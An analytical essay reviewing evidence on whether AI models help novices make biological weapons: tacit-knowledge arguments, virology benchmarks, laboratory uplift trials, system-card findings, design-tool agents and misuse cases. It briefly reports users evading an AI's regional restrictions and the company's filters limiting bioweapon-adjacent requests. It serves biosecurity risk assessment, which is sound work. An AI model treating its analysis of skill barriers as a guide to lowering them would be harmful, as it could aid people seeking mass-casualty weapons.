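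In the 1960s, the Livermore laboratory in the United States recruited three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons and asked them to design one from unclassified sources, as described in Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*. They produced a design, which counts against the view that designing a bomb requires an apprenticeship. But nobody built it, so the experiment could not measure the skill needed to turn drawings into a weapon.

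Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, argues that skill is an even more important barrier to biological weapons. *Barriers to Bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012) found that past programmes could gather the relevant information and expertise and still fail. Her 2014 book of the same name expanded the argument, drawing on interviews with former weapons scientists in the United States, Russia and Kazakhstan. The main obstacle to building a nuclear weapon is obtaining fissile material, which comes at the start. Germs are much easier to obtain, but they are alive and change in response to handling and on their own, so the difficulty comes later and can return at every stage.

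The programmes produced poor results for the money spent, according to the extracts from her book in *Notes on Barriers to Bioweapons*. Soviet scientists loaded several traditional agents into bombs, but in the last two decades of their sixty-year programme they concentrated on engineered pathogens and never got past exploratory work on them. The American programme lasted 27 years and ended with a small arsenal of bombs containing half a dozen agents. Iraq worked for twenty years on bombs that would have destroyed most of the liquid inside them.

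In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's best evidence for tacit knowledge comes from a Soviet factory. A Russian institute sent its anthrax weapon to Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, for production. The staff there were trained, had state funding and did not need to hide from the police. They received samples and extensive written protocols but still could not make the weapon. They filled the gaps in their knowledge only when a team from the institute came to work beside them. Adapting the process to the local equipment and conditions then took three more years, and the finished weapon differed from the original.

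Other failures in her account had more to do with bad management. The Soviet authorities kept units apart to protect secrets, and this repeatedly caused trouble when one unit had to produce in bulk what another had developed. Managers in the Soviet and Iraqi programmes punished failure harshly, so staff reported false results. A lone actor avoids both problems, with no other department to hand work to and no superiors to deceive. But a lone actor also has no experienced colleagues to learn from, and learning from such colleagues was what finally helped at Stepnogorsk.

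James Revill and Catherine Jefferson (2014) shared Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view. In *Tacit Knowledge and the Biological Weapons Regime*, they argued that people who overlook these difficulties get a distorted picture of the threat from new biotechnology and adopt flawed policies to contain it. Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016) discuss the two works together in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, a set of mostly admiring reviews of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book.

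One of the reviewers, the political scientist Jacques Hymans, criticises the book for never defining success. Its standard seems to be a weapon that an army would want, with precise targeting, predictable effects and protection for friendly troops. Someone who only wants mass death needs none of these. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet plant at Sverdlovsk, and Hymans writes that it might have killed tens of thousands of people if the wind had been blowing towards the city. Yet the book dates large-scale testing of the Soviet anthrax weapon to the late 1980s, so by its standard the programme was still years from having a weapon when the leak happened.

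Hymans did not conclude that individuals could do the same, and he called the idea of a terrorist making such weapons in a basement "a complete Hollywood fantasy". The plant at Sverdlovsk belonged to an enormous state programme. But his objection limits what the historical record can prove. Much of the work these programmes failed at was mass production and delivery, which matter less for a contagious virus. The record is good evidence that instructions alone are seldom enough, but weaker evidence about how much skill Righetti's attacker would need to copy a known virus on a small scale.

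### How much skill an attacker needs

These programmes are also old. Biologists can now buy kits and services for many things that their predecessors had to make by hand, and they can order DNA from a company. In *Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology* (2018), the US National Academies judged that a person with relatively common laboratory skills could produce some viruses. This weakens the claim that such work needs a large team with rare expertise. But these skills are common among people who have trained in a laboratory, so the judgement does not show that a novice could do it.

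Ben Ouagrham-Gormley writes that since the 1980s people have expected each new technology to make expertise unnecessary, including synthetic biology, DNA synthesis, the gene-editing tool CRISPR and now AI. New machines rarely automate a whole task, and their users still have to notice when something has gone wrong. This history is a reason to be cautious about the latest prediction, but AI, unlike a gene-editing kit, can answer questions about the rest of the project.

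The most direct challenge to the idea of a tacit knowledge barrier came in October 2026 from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological threats. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, by Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, draws on about sixty years of combined laboratory experience at SecureBio. They object that the phrase "tacit knowledge" covers everything from using a pipette, the basic tool for moving small amounts of liquid, to diagnosing a failure that nobody has seen before. They argue that grouping these skills together makes the barrier look higher than it is, and they rank the skills by how long people take to learn them.

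| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques, such as pipetting and sterile work | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adjusting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

Jia and colleagues argue that ordinary people can learn the basics. They cite the 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences that American institutions awarded in 2022, and the 7,500 students who compete each year in iGEM, an engineering biology contest. Some teenagers have grown gene-edited bacteria at home. Most of the students had teachers and a working laboratory, so they are better evidence of how fast people learn with help than of how fast they learn alone. The teenagers are a closer comparison to someone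 working alone, though gene-edited bacteria are much easier to make than a dangerous virus.

Olvera's practitioners make the same skills sound much harder. *Tacit Knowledge*, the second essay in her series, compares biology to plumbing or surgery, which people learn by watching others and then failing under supervision for years. Biological material is fragile, and contamination multiplies because it is alive. Someone working in a garage might lose one culture after another and not understand why for weeks, if ever. A reader who had worked with DNA replied that this was a slight exaggeration, and that basic coordination and first-year chemistry are enough for most of the work.

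The two sides disagree less about the simplest skills than their papers' titles suggest. Olvera reports that students sometimes need more than fifty attempts to pipette correctly. Fifty attempts can fit into the few days that SecureBio's scientists allow for learning manual techniques with supervision. Jia and colleagues also accept that expert judgement, which is towards the bottom of their table, is a legitimate barrier that often takes years of practice and mentorship to overcome.

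They disagree about whether an attacker needs that judgement. Jia and colleagues say that the simplest route to misuse requires only foundational skills. If they are right, a patient novice could acquire the skills within months, even without AI. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley maintains that no procedure works unchanged in a new place, because water, equipment and reagents all differ. If she is right, every attacker has to adjust the procedure, and that work falls in the table's months-to-years range. The number of people with biology degrees shows how many have learned the basics, but not whether the basics are enough. Evidence on that would have to come from people attempting comparable but harmless work in an unfamiliar laboratory.

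Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, looked for such evidence in a real attack. They argue that developers' safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge and so create a false sense of security. Their main case is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. The case shows that a determined person can do difficult practical work in order to kill. But Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument depends on the tendency of living things to mutate or die in storage, and chemicals do neither. Brent and McKelvey's other evidence, on past efforts to document the steps for producing contagious viruses, is more relevant, because the more fully such work is recorded, the less of it remains tacit.

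Automation could eventually make the argument obsolete. Olvera notes that pharmaceutical companies already use robots that repeat an expert's small adjustments, but experts must recalibrate them for each new task. Even the most sceptical specialists she interviewed expected that general-purpose laboratory robots, guided by AI that had learned from thousands of experiments, could one day make this expertise transferable. They did not think a novice could use such a system today.

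### The Virology Capabilities Test

Most early tests of AI models in biology covered textbook knowledge, which a good model can be expected to have. Jasper Götting of SecureBio and his colleagues designed the *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025) to measure the practical knowledge that virologists use in the lab. It has 322 questions, many with images, written with the help of practising virologists. A typical question describes an experiment that has gone wrong and lists several statements about it. A person or model scores only by selecting all the correct statements and no others.

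Götting and his colleagues gave virologists questions tailored to their specialities and let them use the internet. On average, they answered 22.1 per cent correctly. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scored 43.8 per cent on the test and did better than 94 per cent of the experts. The October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cited the result as an example of AI drawing on knowledge that virologists consider rare, but called the wider evidence on AI and biological weapons "limited and contested". At the end of 2026, o3 is several generations old, so its score is a poor guide to the limits of current models.

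Götting has suggested that a model with no laboratory experience can know these things because some of what biologists call tacit knowledge has been written down, but in scattered places. One laboratory's trick may be in the appendix of a thesis and another's in an old forum post, and no working scientist has time to read every such source. A model trained on a large share of the world's text can bring them together. The test results support this, because anything o3 answered correctly was either written down somewhere or possible to infer from what was. To that extent, virologists have been overestimating how much of their knowledge can't be written down.

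But a written test can include only knowledge that someone can put into a question with a definite answer. It therefore tests weak tacit knowledge, and the images extend it a little towards what people learn to recognise by sight. A perfect score would not show how well a model could teach somatic skill, and it would be no evidence about the communal knowledge that the staff at Stepnogorsk lacked. Olvera counts the test among the few serious attempts to examine practical knowledge, but considers it an open question whether any of them captures enough to predict what people could do in a laboratory.

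The experts' scores are another reason not to equate answers with ability. They got almost four in five of the questions wrong, yet they work successfully with viruses for a living. They can repeat an experiment, examine the result and ask a colleague, so they do not need to identify every fault from a description. If people can do the work without a high score, there is no reason to assume that access to a high-scoring model is enough to do it.

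The questions also include work that a novice would have to do. A virologist has already noticed that the experiment failed, decided which details matter and chosen an informative picture. A novice might not notice the problem, or might leave out the one detail that explains it. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds that users without some grounding in the field cannot tell which of a model's instructions are wrong, and cites recent experiments in which AI-generated protocols contained critical errors. A better model would make fewer errors and could also prompt the novice for missing details, which a multiple-choice test does not allow.

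Trial and error can make up for some wrong answers. Suppose a project runs into ten separate problems, and the model's first suggestion has a 43.8 per cent chance of solving each one, the same as o3's score. Someone who could try only one suggestion per problem would solve all ten in about one project in 4,000. With three independent suggestions per problem, the chance would rise to 14 per cent, and with five to 56 per cent. The figures for repeated tries are too favourable, because a model that does not know the answer may be wrong every time. They also assume that the user can tell when a suggestion has worked and has the time and materials to try again. The same model might therefore be anything from almost useless to very valuable, depending on how quickly the user's mistakes become visible and how long they are prepared to continue.

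## Experiments with novices and AI in biology

Researchers measure uplift directly in controlled trials. They give one group of novices AI and the internet, give another group the internet alone, and compare what the two groups achieve.

### Plans on paper

In the first trials, participants only wrote plans, which are cheap and safe to collect. In 2023, RAND researchers had teams plan a biological attack, some with a chatbot and some without, and found no statistically significant difference between the plans. By mid-2025, similar trials were finding a difference. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes several in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. Biodefence experts gave much higher scores to people who had used Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed, and found substantially fewer critical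 failures in their plans.

The groups had only 8 to 10 people each, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). A plan can also score well even if its author could never carry it out. In July 2025, the institute listed Anthropic as the only one of seven leading developers to have reported a trial of this kind. Anthropic had run a laboratory pilot in 2024 and saw no sign of uplift, but the pilot involved eight people and fairly basic procedures. Everyone did surprisingly well, including the people without AI, so the model had little room to improve their results.

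### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The largest public trial of novices doing real laboratory work took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The research organisation Active Site ran it, with part of the funding from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which Anthropic co-sponsored the trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.) The paper describes earlier laboratory studies, including work by the UK government's AI Security Institute, as small or short.

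The 153 participants had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half had a background in a biological subject. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to an AI group and 76 to an internet group. The AI group could use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions, or about four weeks of full-time work spread over eight weeks.

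Participants attempted five harmless tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive (cell culture), joining pieces of DNA into larger molecules (molecular cloning) and producing a harmless virus. The other two tested whether participants could measure small volumes of liquid and the amount of RNA in a sample. They received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

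| Outcome | Internet group | AI group | Ratio, AI to internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Cell culture | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 1.25 |
| Cell culture, regular attenders only | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 1.28 |

The first row gives the main result, which the researchers had named in advance, and it shows no benefit from AI. But only nine people completed all three tasks, and Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* says that "one or two lucky participants can swing the result". Two more successes in the AI group would have put that group ahead.

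The researchers had expected far more people to succeed. They chose the trial's size by assuming that 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group would finish the core tasks. A panel of subject experts and superforecasters predicted 12 and 27 per cent. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have meant about 12 per cent of the AI group finishing. It had a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would have meant about 17 per cent finishing.

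The trial can still rule out a very large effect. By a standard calculation from the nine successes, the 95 per cent interval for the difference between the groups runs from about 10 percentage points in favour of the internet group to about 7 in favour of the AI group. Righetti, one of the trial's two senior authors, assumed a gain of ten points in the AI case of his bioterrorism model. The AI models of mid-2025 therefore probably provided a smaller gain than he assumed, at least with this amount of working time. Someone who worked full-time for the three months in Righetti's test would have about three times as many hours as the trial's participants.

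### Results short of the finish

AI helped most with cell culture, where the AI group's success rate was 13.5 percentage points higher. If AI made no difference, a gap that large in its favour would arise by chance about 6 times in 100. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner and with fewer attempts. Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference was statistically significant, but that comparison excludes dropouts, and AI may have affected who dropped out. The researchers also tested four tasks without adjusting for the number of tests, so one result near the usual threshold for significance is not very surprising.

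Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model that pooled the results of all five tasks. It estimates that AI multiplied the chance of completing the core sequence by 1.32, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.69 to 2.35. For a typical task of this kind, the estimate is 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5 per cent probability that the effect is positive. The model uses much more of the data than an analysis of the nine successes alone. However, the researchers chose it after seeing how few people had finished, and it assumes that AI's effects on different tasks are similar.

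The researchers also divided the four later tasks into 22 steps and recorded how far each person got. A larger share of the AI group than of the other group completed each step except the final one in molecular cloning. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a group that gets ahead at the first step of a task tends to stay ahead at the next. A statistical model that allows for this put the probability that AI helped people get further at between 81 and 96 per cent, depending on the task.

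Faster progress could matter more to an attacker who might otherwise give up than to these participants. The researchers paid them by the hour, with a bonus for staying to the end, and on average they attended 37 of the 39 sessions. The trial therefore could not show whether AI keeps people from giving up.

Participants in the AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but their belief that AI was helping them declined between the second and eighth weeks. Over the same period, people in the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which makes sense for skills that people learn by watching. Heavier users of AI did not do significantly better at cell culture, though the uncertainty interval includes a sizeable benefit.

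The internet group's results also support Jia and colleagues' argument that ordinary people can learn the basic manual skills of laboratory work fairly quickly. The researchers had expected cell culture to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group managed it with neither a mentor nor AI. Molecular cloning and virus production were harder, and much of the difficulty in cloning came before the hands-on work began.

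### Better answers on a screen

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.63 to 6.87. All the work took place on computers, whereas the Active Site trial, whose results appeared in the same month and seem at first to contradict these, took place in a laboratory. Both studies used models from the same generation.

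The participants worked on eight sets of biology problems, including the Virology Capabilities Test, and had up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy answered the multiple-choice and written questions over two months, alternating between using AI and working without it. Another 47, with scientific or technical backgrounds and some programming experience, did the long coding and design tasks. Most of these 47 did one task, either with AI or without it.

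In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices with AI beat experts who had the internet but no AI on three of the four question sets with expert results. This is less remarkable than it sounds, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, and a model that already scores above the experts will raise the score of anyone who copies its answers. The study also depends heavily on the ten people who answered most of the questions, some participants had experience testing language models, and everyone knew whether they were supposed to be getting help.

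A large multiple can also describe a modest success rate. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical commentary on the study, gives novices' accuracy as about 5 per cent without AI and 17 per cent with it. The ratio of those figures is 3.4, so the published 4.16 presumably reflects some statistical adjustment. For a long project in which every step has to work, the 17 per cent matters more than the multiple.

The models often scored higher on their own than the novices did when using them, so the novices must have asked poor questions, left out information or rejected correct answers. Scale AI, where several of the researchers worked, concludes that the risk depends heavily on how people use a model, not only on its ability. This may support the scarcity argument, since novices get less out of a model than its test scores suggest. But the gap would shrink if people learned to use AI better or if models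 handled vague questions better.

The two studies are compatible. A novice can score a point in an on-screen test by passing on a model's answer, but in a laboratory the novice has to act on the answer, notice whether it worked and then do the next step.

### Wrong advice and clumsy hands

Many people took Active Site's result as confirmation that tacit knowledge keeps novices from doing this work. If the participants had failed because they could not carry out good advice from the models, better models would not help much. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans checked this explanation against the participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a joint project of SecureBio and RAND. They looked closely at the molecular cloning task.

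Before starting the practical work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set and the right method for joining them. This step was purely intellectual, the kind of problem where a language model ought to help most. According to the original analysis, 60 people in the AI group requested materials, and 56 of them requested the right ones. Only 12 of those 56 went on to succeed, so the other 44 appeared to have had a good plan but failed at the lab work.

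But many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of which were the right ones. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore looked up what each person had used in their last attempt.

| AI group in the cloning task | People | Share of the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned to the group | 77 | |
| Requested materials | 60 | 78% |
| Used the right pieces of DNA | 33 | 55% |
| Also used the right method | 29 | 88% |
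| Succeeded | 12 | 41% |

Only 29 of the people who requested materials had a plan that could have worked. The other 31 would have failed even with perfect technique. Twelve of the 29 succeeded, so the success rate at the bench was about 41 per cent, rather than the 21 per cent implied by the original coding. The transcripts show that the models often gave incorrect advice, and Hong and colleagues had also noted that the models frequently got the DNA sequences and materials wrong.

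This weakens the claim that the novices failed mainly because they lacked practical lab skills. Roughly half of those who requested materials went wrong in the planning, though 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed in the lab work.

The 41 per cent probably overstates how well the others would have done with a correct plan. People who arrived at one despite unreliable advice may have been more careful, better at questioning the model or already better informed about biology, and the same qualities would have helped them in the lab. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore write that the rate "could be as high as" 41 per cent. The figure could also be too low, because they judged each person by the last attempt. Someone who found the right plan in the final week would count as failing at the lab work despite having had little time to practise.

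Cloning was the only task in which the internet group did better than the AI group, so at least 12 of the internet group's 76 members must have succeeded at it without advice from a model. AI's mistakes help to explain why it gave no advantage in cloning, but people could still complete the task because they could look for the answer elsewhere.

A rough calculation suggests that better advice might have given the AI group an advantage of about four percentage points over the internet group, which is still well below ten. If all 60 people who requested materials had had a workable plan, and 41 per cent of them had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the cloning task. Of the 12 who actually completed it, 4 also completed the other two core tasks. At that rate, about eight of the 25 would have finished all three, or 11 per cent of the AI group.

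The estimate generously assumes that the other 31 people were as able as the 29. But it corrects for only one kind of mistake, and a model that no longer made that mistake would probably give better advice on the other tasks too.

Mak is an author of both this analysis and SecureBio's argument against the idea of a tacit knowledge barrier, which was published nine days earlier. The conclusion favors SecureBio's position, but it comes from a simple count of what people wrote in their notebooks. A prediction about newer models needs evidence beyond that count.

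### Models from 2026

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the serious mistakes that misled participants in 2025. They also report that the newer models handle badly written prompts much better, which may matter more because novices write such prompts. Both comparisons concern the quality of the advice, so they don't measure how many of the 77 people would have succeeded with a newer model. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described trials with more advanced models as future work.

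Other recent tests suggest that the advice is still far from reliable on harder problems. *BenchBench-Cloning* (October 2026) asked models to design complete cloning experiments, a harder task than choosing from a small set of DNA pieces. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, passed 27 per cent of the tasks that required a full protocol. Given ten attempts at each, it still failed to solve 14 of the 50. The failed plans were often nearly right, with errors that an experienced molecular biologist would catch in a routine check, and the failures rarely came from a lack of basic knowledge. *BenchBench-Cloning* therefore concludes that an expert still needs to review the plans.

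A novice cannot provide that review. Given ten attempts at each task, the model produced a workable plan for 36 of the 50 tasks, but someone without training could only tell which plan worked by trying them in the laboratory. The authors suggest that models could learn to check their own plans. If that works, newer models could become much more useful to novices without learning any more biology.

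AI agents are also weak at deciding which experiment to do next. In *LabBench* (September 2026), Reilly, Damon and McKinnon gave agents the records of 20 real laboratory projects, up to a point at which the scientists had made a decision, and asked what experiment should follow. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8 per cent of the marking criteria and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5 per cent. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but seldom chose the right next one. Their responses to one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge, but novices are poorly placed to supply such hints. The criteria reflect what each laboratory decided, so an agent could lose marks for a different but sensible choice.

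Many older tests have become too easy to be informative. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that recent progress is concentrated in difficult tasks that researchers think are relevant to real risks. The gains since mid-2025 are therefore hard to dismiss as slightly higher scores on familiar tests, but we can't estimate from them how many novices would succeed.

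### What developers report

Developers publish their own assessments in system cards, which describe how they tested a new model. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 states that the underlying model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known chemical or biological weapon. In 2025, Anthropic had said only that it could no longer confidently rule out such help from Claude Opus 4. The newer judgement is much closer to Amodei's position than to the scarcity argument.

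That statement is a judgement about capability, not the result of a trial showing that novices complete more laboratory work with the model. "Meaningfully help" also has no success rate attached, so the gain could be small or large. Anthropic judged, however, that the less capable Sonnet 5 provides limited uplift to people who otherwise lack the ability.

The trials in recent cards mostly involve people with more training. For Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, Anthropic recruited biologists with doctorate-level training but no expertise in weapons, according to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the card. *Section 2*, from the same notes, records an average of 4.3 critical failures in virology protocols written with Mythos Preview, compared with 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for the older Opus 4.5. Nobody produced a complete protocol. The newest model did best, but Opus 4.6 did worse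 than its predecessor, so either progress was uneven or the trials were too small to measure it precisely.

Anthropic's November card for Mythos 5.2, quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), includes 16-hour exercises in which some teams were experts. In an exercise about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have completed the task in the time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, while their estimate for work done with Opus 5.5 was 8.4. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". If people with relevant training could not correct those errors in 16 hours, novices would probably struggle more, though an easier goal would demand less judgement.

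*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes OpenAI's tests of whether the model, working alone, can predict the results of unpublished experiments, invent computational methods and carry out a simulated laboratory workflow on harmless organisms. As models take over whole tasks, the user's skill at asking questions will matter less, so such tests could become a better guide to how much AI helps novices. But a simulation leaves out the practical work at which 17 people with a workable plan failed in 2025.

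Companies also combine evidence about a model's capabilities with evidence about their safeguards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) rated the risk of its models helping people to make known chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". That rating depends partly on how well the safeguards against misuse work, so it can't show that the models would give novices little help without them.

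### How scarce the skill remains

The laboratory trial supports the scarcity argument as it applied to the AI of mid-2025. A fully equipped laboratory, eight weeks and unfiltered access to the best models were not enough for 95 per cent of the AI group to complete the core tasks. In Righetti's model, multiplying every group's laboratory success by the trial's pooled estimate of 1.32 would raise the annual chance of an epidemic from 0.17 to about 0.22 per cent. Using the top of the interval, 2.35, would raise it to 0.40 per cent. Both are far below the 1.4 per cent of his AI case. (This applies a result from novices to biology PhDs as well, who might gain more or less.)

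The internet group's results fit the argument less well. In the survey Righetti used, the median estimate was that 0.8 per cent of people with a science bachelor's degree could make a virus in three months without advanced AI. In the trial, 6.6 per cent of the internet group completed the core tasks in less than three months. The comparison is loose, because Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and let people do the tasks separately rather than as one project. Still, if basic laboratory skill is easier to learn than experts assume, it was never quite as scarce as it would have to be for the argument to hold.

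The trial is probably a poor guide to how often an attack would succeed, because it left out everything that Righetti counts as operational success. It is less clear whether this makes the estimate of uplift too high or too low. AI might help a good deal with planning and buying supplies. But each extra step is another chance for a wrong answer to ruin the project, and an attacker would have no laboratory staff to tell them whether a sample had passed.

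In the cloning task, about half of the participants who got as far as requesting materials had a plan that could not work, and better advice can fix that. If nearly everyone had planned well but failed in carrying out the plan, that would have been strong evidence that novices will keep failing however much the models know. The result therefore favours the claim that catastrophes will be rare only while skill stays scarce over the claim that they will be rare however good the tools become.

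Repeating the Active Site trial with current models and the same tasks would show how much has changed, but it would need more than twice as many people in each group. If 6.6 per cent of the internet group succeeded again, researchers would need about 170 people per group for a 90 per cent chance of detecting a gain of ten percentage points.

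## Experts, states and specialised design tools

Trials with novices help estimate how many people could attack. But the scarcity argument also depends on the assumption, usually unstated, that few attackers would do little harm. Expected deaths depend on how many people attack, how often they succeed and how many people each success kills. If AI halved the number of attackers but made each success four times as deadly, expected deaths would double. Similarly, Righetti's estimate of deaths nearly quadruples when AI also helps identify pandemic viruses, although no more people are able to attack.

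### More attackers and worse attacks

*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) linked these two dangers to two kinds of AI. Chatbots make existing knowledge easier to use, so they mainly increase the number of people who can use known methods. Biological design tools are AI models trained on biological data to predict or design proteins, genomes or other biological parts. Sandbrink expected these tools mainly to raise the "ceiling of harm" by helping skilled people cause more harm than they otherwise could.

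Some biologists think natural pathogens face a trade-off between spreading easily and causing severe disease. Sandbrink gave this as an example of a limit that design tools might one day allow someone to overcome. He considered terrorism with a pathogen designed this way unlikely, because very few people have the motive and the design work would take a lot of skill, time and resources even with AI. He therefore accepted much of the scarcity argument, but he still worried because the few who succeeded might do far more damage. He also called most of these risks speculative, and the design tools of 2023 could make only proteins with fairly simple, single functions.

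Increases in the number of capable attackers and in the deadliness of each attack multiply. In Righetti's AI case, the expected number of capable attackers rises about eightfold. If design tools also made each successful attack four times as deadly, expected deaths would rise about 32-fold.

Design tools have improved since 2023. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, describe how researchers used AI models trained on DNA to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the viruses worked. However, no published study has used AI to design a new human pathogen from start to finish and confirmed the result in a laboratory. Chan and colleagues treat designing a protein, writing a genome, building a live organism and building a dangerous one as separate achievements. A pathogen capable of mass harm would probably need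 several traits at once, such as spreading efficiently and evading immunity, and an entirely new sequence can lack all of them. A better design also doesn't remove the obstacle Montague considers hardest, finding out whether an organism will spread in the outside world.

Access to the tools is only a small barrier. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis that found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools and examined 57 of the most advanced in detail. Of those it classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5 per cent were fully open source, so anyone could download them. The main barrier has been that these tools are hard to use well.

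### Agents that run the tools

AI agents could lower that barrier. An agent can plan an analysis, write the code, run a specialised model and check the results. *AI for Biologists* (2026) likens the standard that now connects agents to such tools to USB, because once someone has packaged a tool, any compatible agent can use it. Sandbrink had predicted that chatbots might let people use design tools through plain language. In February 2026, Transformer's reporter still could not ask an ordinary chatbot to run AlphaFold, and a researcher at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience expected this to change over the next few years.

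*Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, published later in 2026 by Lee, Worland and colleagues at RAND, found that agents could already do much of this. The team tested agents based on seven leading models. Many scored around 80 per cent when asked which tool performs a given function, but all did worse when they had to work out from a research scenario which tool was needed. They could also operate the two tools in the study, though seldom with perfect consistency. Giving an agent more biological detail did not reliably improve its work. This is a little surprising, since one might expect experts to get better results than novices partly because they know what to tell the agent.

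Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)*, gave agents the harder project of redesigning, entirely on a computer, a protein from a virus that infects people. On three tasks, they compared the agents with 11 researchers who had a doctorate or equivalent experience and worked without AI. The table gives average scores out of 1 for the two best models.

| Task | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Pro | Human experts |
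|---|---|---|---|
| Plan the whole project | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| Run the design tool | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Choose the best designs | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| Decide what to change in the protein | 0.20 | 0.30 | Not tested |

Gemini 3 Pro was the only model to get a perfect score at least once in ten attempts on each of the eight steps after planning. Multiplying its success rates gives a 2.7 per cent chance of completing all eight perfectly. This overestimates its chance of completing them unaided, because the researchers supplied the correct answers to earlier steps where a later one needed them. The agents were good at finding files and choosing software, but bad at deciding which parts of the protein to change.

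These results may understate what newer models can do. Seven of the 15 models, all from Anthropic and OpenAI, refused every task, and they included some of the most capable in the study. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security non-profit, also notes in *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) that some companies' policies are slowing public access to agents that use biological tools. Agents have achieved more on harmless work. *Protein Design with Agent Rosetta* (Teneggi, 2026) reports that an agent matched specialised models and human experts at protein design once researchers had built it a suitable interface to the software. Written instructions alone often failed. Chan and colleagues add that Claude, working on its own, has designed proteins that bind to chosen targets and worked in experiments.

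By 2026, people could run a design tool without being specialists, but they usually still needed specialist knowledge to decide what to design. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* concludes that combining AI agents with these tools could both let in people with less expertise and help experts develop more advanced threats. The distinction between more attackers and worse attacks is still useful, but it no longer matches the distinction between general-purpose AI and specialised design tools.

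### Five cases with unclear intent

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which people used Claude for work that could support the development of biological weapons. The users were working scientists, and the company wrote, "We do not assert that they intended harm". In several cases they had evaded Claude's regional restrictions. Anthropic banned the accounts it found and withheld the names of the institutions and countries.

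In the first case, someone wanted help with a grant application for research that would alter how a mosquito-borne virus spreads and evades immunity. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but the work would take place at a military institute. Anthropic's filters blocked the requests. In the second, a researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The filters limited this person to Anthropic's weaker models, and the company judged the help they gave to be mostly clerical.

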